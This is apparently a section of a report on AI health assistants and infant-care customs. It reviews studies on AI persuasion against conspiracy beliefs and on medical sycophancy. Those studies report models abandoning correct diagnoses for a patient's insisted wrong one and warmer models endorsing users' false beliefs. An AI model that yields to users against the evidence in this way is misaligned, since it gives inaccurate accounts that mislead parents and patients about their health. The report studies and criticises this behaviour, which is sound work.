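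### Facts, stories and honesty about the aim

Some experiments on conspiracy theories help explain why AI corrections work when they do. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked 2,193 American adults to name a conspiracy theory they believed, then had most of them talk with an AI that argued against it. To see what made the AI persuasive, the researchers removed one possible factor at a time.

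In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoning relied much more on stories and metaphors, and lowered belief by only 3.8 points. An AI instructed to inform rather than persuade lowered it by 11.6 points. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

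People who knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds still lowered their belief by 9.1 points. This is the most useful result for an honest assistant, because it gives no sign that correction depends on hiding the AI's purpose. Openness may still make correction slightly less effective, since the experiment could reliably detect only large differences.

Beliefs that friends and family shared also shifted, which is encouraging for changing customs. But a conspiracy theory is mainly a claim about what happened, and a person can give it up without telling anyone, whereas a mother who stops giving her baby water has to explain herself to her mother-in-law. The experiment also doesn't show that stories do harm, because facts were removed as stories were added. A real story told alongside good evidence might work as well as the evidence alone, or better.

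In Sehgal and colleagues' trial, parents whose conversations contained more personalised empathy had lower intention to vaccinate. The empathy may have taken up time the chatbot needed for facts, but it is just as possible that the most reluctant parents drew more sympathetic replies.

### Agreeing with the parent

An assistant can't correct a harmful practice if it gives way as soon as the parent objects. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with what the user believes regardless of the evidence.

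In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) used 1,391 medical cases to measure how often nine models gave in to a patient's wrong belief. Each model first gave its most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis, without adding any symptoms. On average, the models made it their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. The rate was 32.1% when the wrong disease was close to the right one. It also rose when the patient claimed to have a rare disease and a history of doctors dismissing them.

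The two commercial models did better. Claude Sonnet 5 gave in to a closely related wrong diagnosis 10.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna 15.7%. When patients insisted on a disease that the researchers had made up, Claude never accepted it, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it in 2.8% of conversations, and Gemma 3, an older open model, accepted it in half.

When a patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations. Parents often raise similar objections, such as "My mother-in-law says that can't be right." She may be right, so the assistant should recheck its answer, but her doubt isn't a reason to change the advice because it adds no new facts about the baby.

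The test is limited because it included no patients under 12, used only English, and turned off the models' option to reason before answering. Its patients also disputed a diagnosis rather than the safety of a custom. A wrong belief about gripe water is often milder and more open to argument than a wrong diagnosis, so an assistant might give way more readily or have better grounds for doing so.

Friendliness may make this worse. Manoranjan and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained to be warmer endorsed users' false beliefs more often, and the Rajasthan workers followed almost any wrong advice that came from a friendly peer. A warm assistant could therefore be more likely both to accept a parent's mistake and to be believed, although no experiment has tested the two effects together. Myna Bolo, the Mumbai chatbot, already uses a friendly voice, calling its users "Didi", or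 elder sister, in the answers that Dey and colleagues reproduce. Warning people about sycophancy doesn't seem to solve the problem. In another experiment that Manoranjan and colleagues cite, warnings changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

Training assistants to disagree more would also cause errors, because families are sometimes right about caregiving customs. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual test of health answers, checks for sycophancy with questions from users who believe in things like homeopathy, crystal healing for cancer or the dangers of vaccines. An assistant could do well on these questions by contradicting everyone. A fairer score would apply the formula from Rajasthan to the assistant, subtracting how often it agrees with users who are wrong from how often it agrees with users who are right. The test would then need questions from both kinds of user,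 such as a grandmother in Munich who says that a healthy 20-week-old can start solids and another who wants to sweeten the purée with honey.
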